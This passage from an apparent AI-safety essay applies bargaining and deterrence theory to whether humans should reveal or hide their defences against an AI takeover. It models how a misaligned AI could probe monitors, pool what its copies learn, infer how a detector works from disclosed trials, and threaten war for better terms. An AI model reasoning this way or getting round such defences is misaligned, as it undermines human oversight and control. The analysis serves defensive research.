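Humans are unlikely to know the AI's threshold precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose they know only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. If they conceal their defences, the AI that starts at 30% expects a 0.48 chance of success, so there is a 90% probability that its threshold is low enough for it to make an attempt. The chance of a takeover is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If humans disclose their defences and this raises the AI's chance to some value r between 0.3 and 0.5, the chance of a takeover is

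r × (r − 0.3)/0.2.

This is about 0.09 when r is 0.35 and about 0.34 when r is 0.45. Disclosure is better than concealment when r is below about 0.39.

For the AI that starts at 70%, the chance of a takeover under concealment is only 0.02, and disclosure does worse once r exceeds about 0.31. So when an AI already thinks human defences are probably strong, it may be wise to conceal even a defence that would lose only part of its effect if disclosed. Humans who are unsure also have reason to wait, because they cannot undo a disclosure.

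### How many chances the AI gets

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire argues that two conflicting sayings about secrecy are each right under certain conditions. Computer security experts often say "there is no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". Disclosure helps both attackers and defenders to some extent, so whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on which of them disclosure would help more.

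He found that secrecy works best against a first attack. A pit covered with leaves will catch the first person who walks over it, but those who follow will step around it. A hidden defence therefore loses value as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one, and share more of what they learn. Secrecy tends to protect software less well than it protects an army's plans because hackers can test the same program thousands of times at almost no cost.

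An AI that runs as many copies could also make many attempts. Suppose a hidden trap catches nine out of ten copies that try to get past it. If ten copies try at once and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, and one success may be enough. But copies of the same model tend to behave alike. If they all used the same method, they would all fail or all succeed, and the chance of any getting through would be 10% however many tried.

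An AI would also lose much of the advantage of having many copies if humans could react to the first failure before the next attempt. If the copies try one after another, and humans shut them all down as soon as they catch one, the AI's chance of success is again 10%. Swire similarly allows for defenders who change a defence between attacks.

How much an AI's other copies learn from its failed attempt depends on how the trap works. If a monitor cuts the power, any copy that notices the outage learns that the monitor exists, but if it quietly reports to an engineer, the copies learn nothing until the engineer acts.

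Human attackers often have reasons not to share what they find. For example, they may want to sell it or avoid attracting the police. Copies of a misaligned AI with the same goals would not have these reasons, so they would probably tell each other everything they could. Humans can help keep a hidden defence useful for longer by limiting the channels between copies.

Unlike with these small probes, the AI may get only one try at taking control, because a failed attempt would put humans on their guard and they might shut it down. Secrecy is most valuable here, because the AI cannot practise against the real defences without giving itself away. Publishing the details of a defence would let the AI build a replica, attack it repeatedly, and approach the real defence only once it had a method that worked.

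### An experiment on revealing that a defence exists

Attackers already practise this way against image classifiers, which are AI models that label pictures. They can alter a picture of a dog so slightly that a human sees no difference but a model labels it a cat. If they have no access to the target model, they work out the changes on a substitute and hope that the same changes will fool the target. Developers can defend a model by, for example, training it on altered pictures. The attacker must then choose whether to practise on a defended substitute or an ordinary one.

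Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what an attacker gains by knowing whether the target is defended. Their evaluation covered nine kinds of attack and 181 models, using two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On average, attackers did better when their substitute model matched the target, with both defended or both undefended. The figures below give the percentage of images that the target got wrong under one attack on ImageNet.

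| The attacker practises on | Target is undefended | Target is defended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An undefended model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| A defended model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the developer reveals its choice, it does best to defend the model. The attacker then practises on a defended substitute, and the model gets 36.41% of the pictures wrong. If the choice is secret, the developer can do slightly better by randomly leaving the model undefended about 22% of the time. An attacker who prepares for a defended model will then sometimes face an undefended one, and the preparation is less suited to it. Secrecy therefore lowers the average error rate by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07%.

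Fenaux and colleagues repeated this analysis for every attack on both collections. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. Real attackers would not limit themselves to one method, so Fenaux and colleagues also let the attacker choose among all nine attacks. Disclosure then left the developer 0.18 percentage points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

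They take this as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security, and point out that their attacker learns only whether a defence exists, not how it works. The effects are very small, though, and the set-up could not have shown a benefit from disclosure. A developer that reveals its choice must commit to one option, while a secretive developer can choose either or mix them, so secrecy can never leave a developer worse off. The attacker in this game also always attacks, so disclosure cannot deter it, and deterrence is the main reason humans might have for showing their defences to an AI.

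The study shows how much an attacker can gain by preparing for the right defence. On CIFAR-10, the best attack using an undefended substitute model raised the error rate of defended models by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack using a defended substitute raised it by 17.19 points. Concealing the defence prevents very little of this gain, because a sensible attacker will assume the model is defended anyway. On ImageNet, an attacker that can choose its method does best by preparing for a defended model about 96% of the time.

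An AI that suspects humans are monitoring it may plan for a monitor even if they never confirm that one exists. If so, humans gain little by hiding the monitor's existence and more by hiding details that the AI could not guess.

### Which defences are worth hiding

Green and Long help to separate such details from the rest by asking how hard a capability is to replace and how easily the adversary can counter it. American submarine tracking in the 1960s was hard to replace and easy to counter, whereas an ordinary missile is hard to counter and its owner can build more. A state therefore has much less to lose by displaying its missiles than by announcing that it can hear submarines.

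The table applies the tests to some possible defences against AI.

| | An AI could easily counter it | An AI could not easily counter it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans could easily replace it | A traffic pattern that engineers can change every day | A limit on outgoing data that any data centre can install |
| Humans could not easily replace it | A method, developed over many years, of detecting deception in a model's internal activity | Manual controls throughout a national power grid |

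The case for secrecy is strongest for the method of detecting deception. An AI that understood it might learn to keep signs of deception out of its internal activity, and humans might have no replacement. The manual controls would take just as long to replace, but they are fairly robust, so humans would lose little by showing them. Humans could also reveal an old traffic pattern with little risk once they had changed to a new one, which would show the AI that they could devise more.

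Both tests are harder to apply to an AI than to a rival state. The United States could study Soviet shipyards and estimate how long it would take to build a quieter submarine. Humans know much less about what a highly capable AI could devise, and it might produce a purely software countermeasure within hours. A defence that looks robust to its designers might therefore be fragile. Humans can also replace some software defences quickly, but only if they notice that the AI has found a way around them.

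### Hiding strength to win the fight

Besides concealing a particular defence to protect it, a strong party may want its opponent to believe that it is weak in general. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev examines this in *Feigning Weakness* (2010). In a crisis, a strong state wants its opponent to know how strong it is, because it will then get a better settlement. But if the crisis ends in war, it would rather have been underestimated, because an opponent that expects an easy victory prepares less. In Slantchev's model, a strong state may therefore forgo a signal that would have proved its strength and behave as a weak state would.

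When China entered the Korean War, for example, it gave up a chance to deter the American advance but gained the advantage of surprise. In early October 1950 it warned, through the Indian ambassador, that it would intervene if American troops advanced into North Korea. American leaders did not believe the warning. China could have made it credible by massing its army in plain view, but instead its soldiers crossed the border at night and hid during the day. The Americans kept advancing, and in late November a Chinese force much larger than they expected drove them back.

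Humans with strong defences could face the same choice. Suppose the AI that starts at 30% would prepare more thoroughly if it knew how strong the defences were, raising its chance of success to 0.45. It would make an attempt whether or not humans showed their strength, so humans would do better to let the AI underestimate them and keep its chance at 0.2. If thorough preparation could raise its chance only to 0.35, humans would do better to show their strength and prevent the attempt.

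This gives an AI another reason to be careful about treating silence as weakness, because humans who say nothing may be hoping that it will attack unprepared. But feigning weakness is much more dangerous for humanity than for a state. China could have lost the battle and survived, whereas humans who invite an AI to make an attempt with a 0.2 chance of success accept the same chance of losing control permanently. The policy therefore makes sense only if they cannot prevent the attempt.

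### Hidden defences may not work

The main drawback of secrecy is that fewer people can find the mistakes in a defence. Between the world wars, the US Navy developed a magnetic exploder that was supposed to set off a torpedo underneath a ship. The navy kept the device so secret that most submarine crews never trained with it. The navy also tested it on a real target only twice, partly to save money, and one of the two torpedoes failed to explode. After the United States entered the war in December 1941, many of its torpedoes exploded too early or not at all, and the navy did not correct the last of the major faults until late 1943.

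The navy could learn from its failures and go on fighting, but humans might discover a fault in their defences against AI only when an AI exploited it, and then have no chance to fix it.

The running example can show when this risk outweighs the benefit of secrecy. Suppose there is a probability f that defences which look strong have a serious flaw, which would give the AI a 0.6 chance of success instead of 0.2. If humans keep the defences secret, an attempt succeeds on average with probability

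0.2(1 − f) + 0.6f = 0.2 + 0.4f.

If humans publish the details, outside experts find and repair any flaw, but the AI also learns enough to raise its chance of success to 0.35. Publication then gives the AI a lower chance than concealment does if f is above 0.375, or above about 0.55 if the experts find only half of all serious flaws. These are high probabilities of a serious flaw for a mature technology, but may not be for a defence against a kind of adversary that nobody has fought.

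Secrecy also prevents other people from using a good defence. Swire counts such use among the benefits of disclosure, along with the improvements that outsiders suggest. If one company developed an excellent monitor and told nobody, an AI could make its attempt through a company with a worse one. This matters a lot if an AI needs to succeed in only one place.

Swire expects outside help to be greatest for things that many people use and understand, such as popular software, and smallest for things like the plan of a particular military operation. Defences against AI fall between these extremes. Thousands of researchers could help improve a method for monitoring models, but hardly anyone outside a data centre could improve its inspection schedule, so publishing the schedule would mainly help the AI.

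AI projects that are entirely secret raise the same concern about unchecked work. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* tentatively proposes a compromise. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making the difficult decisions. Scientists could do alignment research on the latest models and criticise the developer's safety case, its argument that the system is safe enough. Terrorists would not have access to the weights. The compromise leaves open how much the scientists could say in public about the defences a safety case relied on. A published criticism might lead the developer to repair a weakness, but a misaligned AI could read about the weakness before it was repaired.

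## How uncertainty affects an AI's choice to fight and the terms it demands

An AI that cannot find out how strong human defences are has to guess. This uncertainty does not make it more cautious if it is an expected-utility maximiser, the kind of decision-maker that most theories assume. Such an AI gives every outcome a value, weights each value by the probability of that outcome, and picks the option with the highest total. If it can make only one attempt, which either succeeds or fails completely, all that matters about its chances of success is their average.

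In the running example, an attempt is worth 20 to the AI against strong defences and 60 against weak ones, and cooperation is worth 40. If the AI thinks strong defences are 60% likely, an attempt is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 on average, so it cooperates. An attempt would also be worth 36 if the AI knew its chance of success was 0.36, or if it thought the defences were either perfect (64% likely) or useless (36% likely). The AI therefore cooperates in all three cases, even though it knows far more in some than in others.

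This happens because the value of an attempt, pV + (1 − p)F, rises in a straight line with p, so only the average of p matters. The result holds only if V and F are the same against every kind of defence. If strong humans would also punish a failed attempt more harshly, the AI would have to account for that separately.

Secrecy therefore deters such an AI only when it makes the AI's average estimate of its chance of winning lower than the truth would. According to *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, some theories about states predict that uncertainty leads to war through miscalculation, while others predict that it makes states cautious. The article itself proposes that states are on average more prudent when the outcome is harder to foresee. Even if that is true, an AI may lack whatever makes their leaders careful.

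### When uncertainty can change the choice

Some decision-makers dislike unknown odds in themselves. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls, all either red or black. One holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mixture in the other. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black, although no single estimate of the unknown mixture could justify both preferences. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. One way to model it is to assume that people plan for the worst mixture they consider possible.

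Suppose an AI thinks the probability that defences are strong is between 10% and 70%. If it uses the midpoint, 40%, it expects a 0.44 chance of success and makes an attempt. If it plans for the worst case, 70%, it expects a 0.32 chance and holds back. But planning for the worst case could make the AI more dangerous if it is also unsure how humans will treat it. Suppose success is worth 100 to it, failure is worth nothing, and cooperation is worth between 20 and 60. The worst case for cooperation is then 20, less than the 32 it expects from an attempt, so it makes the attempt.

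Uncertainty can also encourage an AI to make an attempt that has several stages. Suppose the AI must get past two barriers. If it knows that its chance at each is 0.6, and the results are independent, its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Now suppose one unknown fact about human competence affects both barriers, so that the chance at each is either 0.3 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average for each barrier is still 0.6, but the overall chance is (0.09 + 0.81)/2 = 0.45. The overall chance is higher because the AI must pass both barriers, and humans who fail at one are now likely to fail at the other. If the AI requires a chance between 0.36 and 0.45, it holds back in the first case and makes an attempt in the second.

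The effect reverses if the AI has two tries and needs only one success. It succeeds 84% of the time if each try has a known 0.6 chance, but only 75% of the time with the uncertain chances, because defences that stop one try will probably stop the other. An AI that maximises expected utility still bases its decision on its average overall chance of success, but it cannot work that out from the average chance for each stage or try.

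An AI that can wait may also gain by first learning more about human defences. Suppose it thinks strong defences are only 30% likely and values an immediate attempt at 48. If it expects to learn within a year how strong they are, it can then cooperate with strong humans and attack weak ones, which is worth 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54. It will wait if it values a payoff next year at more than about 89% of the same payoff now. Uncertainty can therefore delay an attempt even when it does not prevent one, and humans could use the time to improve their defences.

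### Risk aversion in AI systems

Risk aversion, a dislike of gambling, affects an AI even when it knows the odds exactly. So far, the numbers 100, 40 and 0 have measured how much the AI values success, cooperation and failure. Suppose instead that they measure resources, and that the AI values each extra unit less the more it has. The table shows the attempt threshold for three ways of valuing resources.

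| Value the AI places on an amount of resources | Attempt threshold |
| --- | --- |
| The amount itself (risk-neutral) | 0.40 |
| Its square root (risk-averse) | 0.63 |
| Its square (risk-seeking) | 0.16 |

The risk-averse AI would cooperate even if it knew that human defences were weak, because a 0.6 chance of success is below its threshold for fighting. Humans facing it would not need to hide or show their defences. The risk-seeking AI would fight even against strong defences.

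Risk aversion also makes a peaceful deal easier to reach. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of economic models of conflict, assumes that neither side is risk-seeking. Each side then values a guaranteed 36% of the resources at least as much as a 36% chance of winning them all, even before counting the damage and expense of war.

It is hard to say how willing to gamble a developer's AI will be. An AI that wants as many copies of something as possible may be close to risk-neutral, since the last unit of resources makes as many copies as the first. One whose goals need only modest resources would have little reason to gamble once it had them. An AI that can achieve its goal only by taking control might accept very poor odds, because cooperation gives it nothing it wants.

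Developers could try to train AI systems to be risk-averse. They could check this by offering a model small gambles, but its choices might be a poor guide to what it would do if it had a chance to take control. Risk aversion also helps only if cooperation is fairly safe for the AI. Suppose cooperation offers a 40% chance of 100 units and otherwise nothing, perhaps because the company may replace the model. Every AI in the table then has a threshold of 0.4, because fighting and cooperating are both gambles for the same prize.

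### The case for strategic ambiguity

Weak humans can protect themselves by leaving an AI unsure of their strength. If the AI believes there is a 60% chance that human defences are strong, it cooperates whether they are strong or weak. If humans always revealed their strength, the AI would take control in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of cases. Only weak humans benefit from concealment, because strong humans are safe under either policy.

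The policy of silence fails against an AI that initially puts the chance that humans are strong at 30%, which expects a 0.48 chance of success and attacks anyone who offers no proof. The policy also fails if too many strong humans offer proof, because the AI then takes silence as a sign of weakness. Even an AI that starts at 60% will attack silent humans once more than a third of strong humans have proved their strength. Strong humans gain no extra safety by offering proof, but they may have other reasons to do it, such as a company with excellent monitoring that wants to impress its customers or a regulator.

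### What the AI gains by probing

An AI that holds back because it is unsure how strong humans are has a reason to find out. If it believes there is a 60% chance that humans are strong, cooperation gives it 40. If it could learn the truth, it would cooperate with strong humans and attack weak ones, for an average of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48. It should therefore be willing to give up to 8 units for that information. The next table shows the value of perfect information at several levels of belief.

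| Belief that defences are strong | Best the AI can do without information | Average if it learns the truth | Value of learning it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 48 | 54 | 6 |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| 90% | 40 | 42 | 2 |

Information is most useful to the AI at 50%, where it is undecided between fighting and not fighting. If ambiguity only just prevents an attempt, the AI has nearly the strongest possible reason to probe humanity's capacity to resist. At 90%, it has little to gain from probing.

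Humans can deter the AI from probing by catching its probes. Suppose a probe always reveals the truth, but humans sometimes notice it and shut the AI down, leaving it with nothing. At the 60% belief, probing is worthwhile only if humans catch it less than one time in six. Catching a probe also warns humans that the AI may be misaligned.

Even an imperfect report on humanity's defences can be enough to make the AI attack. Suppose the report is equally likely to be right whether the defences are strong or weak. If the AI starts out 60% confident that they are strong, a report of weakness will make it attack if the report has a more than 60% chance of being right. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* similarly finds that whether a nation stays ambiguous about its strength can depend on how accurate its adversaries' intelligence is.

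### Demands that risk a war

An AI might also threaten war to get better terms. Unlike in the all-or-nothing attempt, the AI makes a single demand, and war follows if humanity refuses. Suppose the two sides dispute a prize of 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The winner takes the whole prize, and the AI's chance of winning is again 0.2 or 0.6.

| | Strong humans | Weak humans |
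| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's chance of winning | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| What war is worth to humans | 70 | 30 |
| The most that humans would concede | 30 | 70 |
| What war is worth to the AI | 10 | 50 |

The AI can demand 30, which everyone will accept, or 70, which only weak humans will accept. If it thinks strong defences have probability q, demanding 70 is worth

70(1 − q) + 10q = 70 − 60q.

The larger demand is worth more than 30 whenever q is below two-thirds. If the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that humans are strong, that demand is worth 34, so the AI makes it, and strong humans refuse and go to war. A belief that deters the AI from an all-out attempt can therefore still lead it to make a demand that ends in war 60% of the time.

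Baliga and Sjöström describe a trade-off between risk and reward. A proposer who asks for more gets more if the other side gives way, but makes war more likely. Their survey quotes a historian's account of rulers who seized territory believing they could avoid a war or win one quickly. For example, Frederick the Great invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740, and hard fighting followed.

The result depends on the AI carrying out its threat. Once humans refuse, it can infer that they are strong and that war is worth only 10 to it, so it would rather withdraw the demand and ask for 30. If weak humans expected this, they would refuse the first demand too. The danger is greatest when the AI cannot easily back down, for example because it has already seized a group of data centres and expects humans to shut it down if it gives them back.

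In this game, how uncertain the AI is affects the outcome even if its average chance of winning stays the same. Suppose its chance is 0.32 against strong humans and 0.42 against weak ones. If it believes there is a 60% chance that humans are strong, its average chance of winning is still 0.36, but now strong humans would concede up to 42 and weak ones up to 52. Demanding 52 would yield 34 on average, so the AI demands 42, which both types would accept, and there is no war.

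Taylor's *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) finds a similar pattern when a government divides resources with an armed group whose strength it does not know. While uncertainty is low, the government gives the group enough to guarantee peace, which means giving more as uncertainty rises. Once uncertainty is high, it keeps more for itself and risks war. By this reasoning, being vague about the details of human defences does less harm than leaving an AI unsure whether humans have any real defences.

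### Whether humans can bargain their way out

If humans could prove whether they were strong or weak, the AI would demand 30 from strong humans and 70 from weak ones, and neither would fight. But if the AI initially believed there was a 60% chance that humans were strong, proof would leave them no better off. Strong humans end up with 70 whether they concede 30 or go to war, and weak humans end up with 30 with or without proof. The AI keeps the entire gain from avoiding war because it makes the only offer. If it believed the chance was above two-thirds, always revealing the truth would hurt humans, because weak humans could have conceded only 30 if the AI had remained uncertain.

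If humanity is strong, it might even prefer to conceal its strength, for the same reason that strong states feign weakness in Slantchev's account. In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) notes that leaders have often found ways to prove their capabilities without sacrificing much, but argues that both strong and weak states may still conceal them to keep an opponent unprepared.

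A mediator could help in some cases. If the AI believes there is a 60% chance that humans are strong, it expects 26 from an immediate war, so it should accept a proposal that gives it 30, and strong humans would accept this too. If it puts the chance at 30%, it expects 38 from war, which is more than strong humans will concede, so no single division is acceptable to both. The mediator could offer better terms to humans who say they are strong, but then weak humans would say so as well.

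Baliga and Sjöström explain that in many cases, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace while each side's strength remains private, even if both would keep any agreement they made. A strong side will fight unless it gets a large share, so a weak side has reason to pretend to be strong. To deter this, claiming a large share has to carry some risk of war. Proof of humanity's strength that the AI could check would avoid the problem.

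Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* finds that uncertainty about how much a war would harm each side, including how much humans would suffer, is easier to deal with than uncertainty about strength. If both sides agreed that the AI had a 0.36 chance of winning, both would prefer a settlement that gave the AI 36 percent of what was in dispute to any war that harmed them. A mediator could therefore propose that settlement without knowing how much war would harm either side. An AI that made its own demand might still ask for more and be refused.

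Goldstein expects an AI and humans to argue about whether the AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep an off switch. Conceding either point would make the AI stronger, so humans might then face a larger demand. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after an English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders.

### Why the uncertainty may last

So far this section has treated the AI's uncertainty about human defences as given, but the strength of those defences also depends on what humans choose to build. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study two states that start with no private information, invest in military capacity and then bargain. If bargaining fails, their investments determine the value of war to each state. Across a large class of models, they find that states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their exact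 capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. They suggest that this explains why states spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger.

Suppose that only humans invest in the demand game, that strong defences cost them 10, and that the AI cannot see whether they have built them. Humans would then want to do the opposite of what the AI expects. If the AI were sure that they had built the defences, it would demand 30, and humans could have got the same terms without spending the 10. If it were sure that they had not, it would demand 70, leaving 30 for humans without the defences. Humans who had secretly built them would refuse and get 70 from war, or 60 after subtracting the cost.

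In equilibrium, humans build the defences two-thirds of the time and the AI demands 70 a quarter of the time. War then breaks out in one case in six, and on average humans get 60 and the AI gets 30. If humans always built the defences and proved it, both sides would get the same amounts without any war. But if proving it raised the AI's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.25, humans would get only 55, and would do better to leave the AI uncertain about whether they had built the defences.

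Humans may not know their own strength either. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can spend resources to learn how strong it is before a rival makes it a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The rival cannot see whether the state has spent them. Humans might learn their own strength by secretly having friendly attackers test their defences.

Humans who believed there was a 60% chance that their defences were strong, but had not tested them, would expect 54 from war and concede up to 46. If the AI knew that they were as uncertain as it was, it would demand 46, and they would accept. But this demand would leave them indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when a test is most valuable, in this case worth 9.6 units. If the AI thinks they have run the test, it demands 70 instead. Humans who have not run it will refuse, including those with weak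 defences who would have accepted if they had.

In the model of Gibilisco and colleagues, war is most likely when a state needs a moderate amount of resources to learn its own strength. If learning takes a great many resources, nobody learns and there is no war. If it takes very few, the rival can assume that the state knows its strength. In between, the rival may make the wrong offer because it is unsure what the state knows. A secret testing programme could therefore make bargaining with an AI more dangerous if the AI could not tell whether the programme existed.

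### Ambiguity as a substitute for defences

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) gives a more favourable account of ambiguity. In its model, a small power can pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost very little. A big power then decides whether to attack, knowing whether the small power is armed only if inspectors have told it.

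In the model, the big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that attacks whether or not the small power is armed, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. The small power's leader also has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that he might share his weapons with terrorists. Armed leaders may refuse inspections because, if leaders normally reveal nothing, one who shows his weapons may look crazy and provoke the attack he wanted to prevent. The model therefore has one equilibrium in which the small power always reveals its arms and another in which it never does.

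Baliga and Sjöström focus on cases where the small power would always try to arm if it had to reveal the result. If it can hide the result, doubt gives it some protection, so it has less reason to arm. When weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity reduces arming so much that every type of big power prefers it. When weapons are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists prefer inspections. If weapons are so expensive that the small power would not arm even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

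Doubt about whether the small power is armed can help or hurt it. When it is unarmed, doubt deters some opportunists, but when it is armed, others attack by mistake. In the running example, suppose a takeover would be ten times as bad for humans as the expense of building strong defences, and the AI cannot see whether humans have tried to build them. If building always succeeds, humans who have to reveal the result will all build defences, and the AI will never attack. Under ambiguity, only half will build them, and takeovers will occur in 10% of cases. If building fails 30% of the time, takeovers will occur in 18% of cases when humans have to reveal the result, because the AI can see the failures, and in about 14% under ambiguity.

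Ambiguity about humanity's defences is more attractive when even serious attempts to build them often fail, which may well be true of defences against AI. But ambiguity also gives a company a reason to save money by not building defences and to rely on an AI's belief that other companies have built them.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the big power can also send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. In one equilibrium, many opportunists demand inspections because their decision depends on what they learn. Doves and hawks both send conciliatory messages, since neither needs the information and both prefer an unarmed opponent. Similarly, humans might be able to deter an AI that asked probing questions about their defences, while an AI that showed no interest might be either harmless or determined to attack.

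Openness can prevent arming. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs about military investments that would shift power greatly and rapidly. If a rival could see a state making such an investment, the rival would attack first, so the state does not invest and peace holds. That would be a poor outcome for humans who needed the defence.

### Iraq's ambiguity as a test case

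Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and Baliga and Sjöström think Saddam Hussein deliberately kept other countries guessing in both periods. After he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about it because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this strategy "deterrence by doubt".

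Saddam feared Iran, which might have attacked a weak Iraq, while the United States worried more about a strong one. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this kind of problem, with one adversary inclined to attack a weak country and another to strike first against a country that is becoming strong. Iran did not attack, though it is hard to know whether doubt about Iraq's strength was the reason. The United States invaded in 2003, giving Iraq's suspected weapons as a main justification, and overthrew Saddam.

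Humans could face a similar mix of AI systems with different goals and thresholds, so ambiguity that restrained one might not restrain another. But Iraq is a poor model in other respects. It had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, so other countries had good reason to think it might still have some. Humans have no such record against AI, so an AI may start out too sceptical of their capacity to resist for ambiguity to restrain it.

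Saddam could also obstruct inspectors and keep foreign spies away from his weapons sites. Companies, however, use AI systems inside their own networks and may ask them to write the software their defences run on. Keeping such a system ignorant while still getting useful work out of it would be hard. At a 60% belief, even a source that is right 65% of the time could lead the system to attack.

Finally, one dictator could decide what Iraq would reveal, whereas the defences against AI belong to many companies and governments, some of which will want to show that theirs work. Citizens and regulators also need to know whether a company is protecting them, and hiding weak defences from an AI may hide them from these people too. A regulator could use confidential audits to learn which defences were weak without publishing the results, but only if it could keep its files away from the AI.

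## Showing that a defence works while hiding how it works

Humans can reveal some facts about a defence and hide others. An AI holds back if it believes that its attempt would probably fail, and it may not need to know why. In the running example, partial disclosure would have to convince the AI that human defences are strong while keeping the AI's chance of success close to 0.2, and certainly below its threshold of 0.4.

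Humans can show what a defence achieves while hiding how it works, or announce how likely a check is while hiding where and when it will happen. They can also reveal some defences completely and keep others secret.

### Stealth aircraft in the 1980s

Stealth aircraft are the standard example of showing an effect and hiding the mechanism. Their shapes and materials return so little of a radar's signal that air defences struggle to find them. According to Mahnken, within a year of the first studies in the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had learned from the American press that the United States was working on such aircraft. In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The first stealth fighter, the F-117, entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not show it to the public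 until November 1988. For most of the decade, Soviet planners therefore knew that stealth existed but not exactly what the aircraft looked like or how well they worked.

Brown had reasons besides deterrence for his announcement. The government had cancelled the B-1 bomber and wanted to deflect criticism before an election. The stealth programme would also soon need more money than officials could easily hide.

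Green and Long believe that the United States also deceived the Soviets about how stealth worked. French intelligence had obtained a file, the Farewell Dossier, that showed which Western technologies Soviet spies were seeking. American officials allegedly used it to decide what false information to give the Soviets. In 1986 a US Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was looking for information on stealth. One of the main planners of the deception later claimed, citing unclassified sources, that the Pentagon had released misleading information about stealth aircraft.

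This is weak evidence that the deception took place, and even weaker evidence that it worked. In 1988 the CIA concluded that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat, but the agency had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Green and Long cite this as a sign that the United States still had its advantage after partial disclosure. However, an American intelligence estimate from 1985, which Mahnken describes, had already predicted that Soviet air defences would stay vulnerable for at least ten years, for reasons such as poor sensors, slow research and the huge expense of rebuilding the network. The Soviets might therefore have failed to counter stealth even if nobody had misled them.

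It is also unclear whether stealth deterred the Soviet Union. The Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service, which shows that it took the aircraft seriously, but not that the aircraft made the Soviet Union less likely to start a war.

The Soviets could check Brown's claim against press reports and information from spies, including an engineer who sold them information about the radar of the B-2 stealth bomber. An AI may have no such sources. The United States had its own spy, Adolf Tolkachev, in a Soviet radar design bureau, and could estimate how far the Soviets were from a countermeasure. Humans who reveal that a monitor works would similarly need a way to notice if an AI had begun to understand it.

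### What a demonstration gives away

Evidence that a defence works can also reveal how it works if humans publish too much detail. Suppose an AI knows that a traffic monitor looks for one of 16 possible patterns. Humans then report that the monitor raised an alarm in a trial where the test traffic contained eight specific patterns from that list. The AI now knows that the monitor looks for one of those eight. Three more trials, each halving the remaining patterns, would leave only one. If humans published only the share of attempts that the monitor caught, the AI would learn far less.

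The same problem arises if the AI can run its own tests on the monitor and see each result. Humans could instead let the AI choose a few tests, and an auditor could run them along with many others and report only the total number of alarms. The AI would get some evidence that the trials were fair, but would not know which of its tests had set off the monitor.

In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Humans might in principle use one to prove that a secret monitoring program had raised an alarm on a particular set of test cases. The proof would not show that the same program was running in their data centres, or that it would catch attempts unlike the tests.

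Hiding how a defence works also makes it easier to fake evidence that it works. In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, the United States tested an interceptor that was supposed to hit an incoming missile. Mahnken says the test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, so that the Soviets would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosives but illuminated the target so that the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily, and officials announced a success.

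The Defense Department gave up the deception partly because the Soviets might have discovered it, which would have damaged the reputation of American technology in general. Newspapers reported the story in 1993. An AI that has read about it has a reason to ask how humans set up demonstrations of their own defences, and humans who are hiding how a defence works may be unable to answer fully.

### Announcing the odds of a check

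Some defences depend on the adversary not knowing where they are. Humans can announce how such a defence works, and even how often it operates, as long as they hide its position.

Suppose one guard can protect either site A, which is worth 100 to an attacker, or site B, which is worth 50. The attacker gets nothing if caught and 40 if it cooperates instead of attacking. If the guard is at A with probability g, attacking A is worth 100(1 − g) on average and attacking B is worth 50g. The table shows what the attacker does when humans announce different values of g.

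| Announced chance that the guard is at A | Value of attacking A | Value of attacking B | What the attacker does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | Attacks A |
| Two-thirds | 33.3 | 33.3 | Cooperates |
| 90% | 10 | 45 | Attacks B |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | Attacks B |

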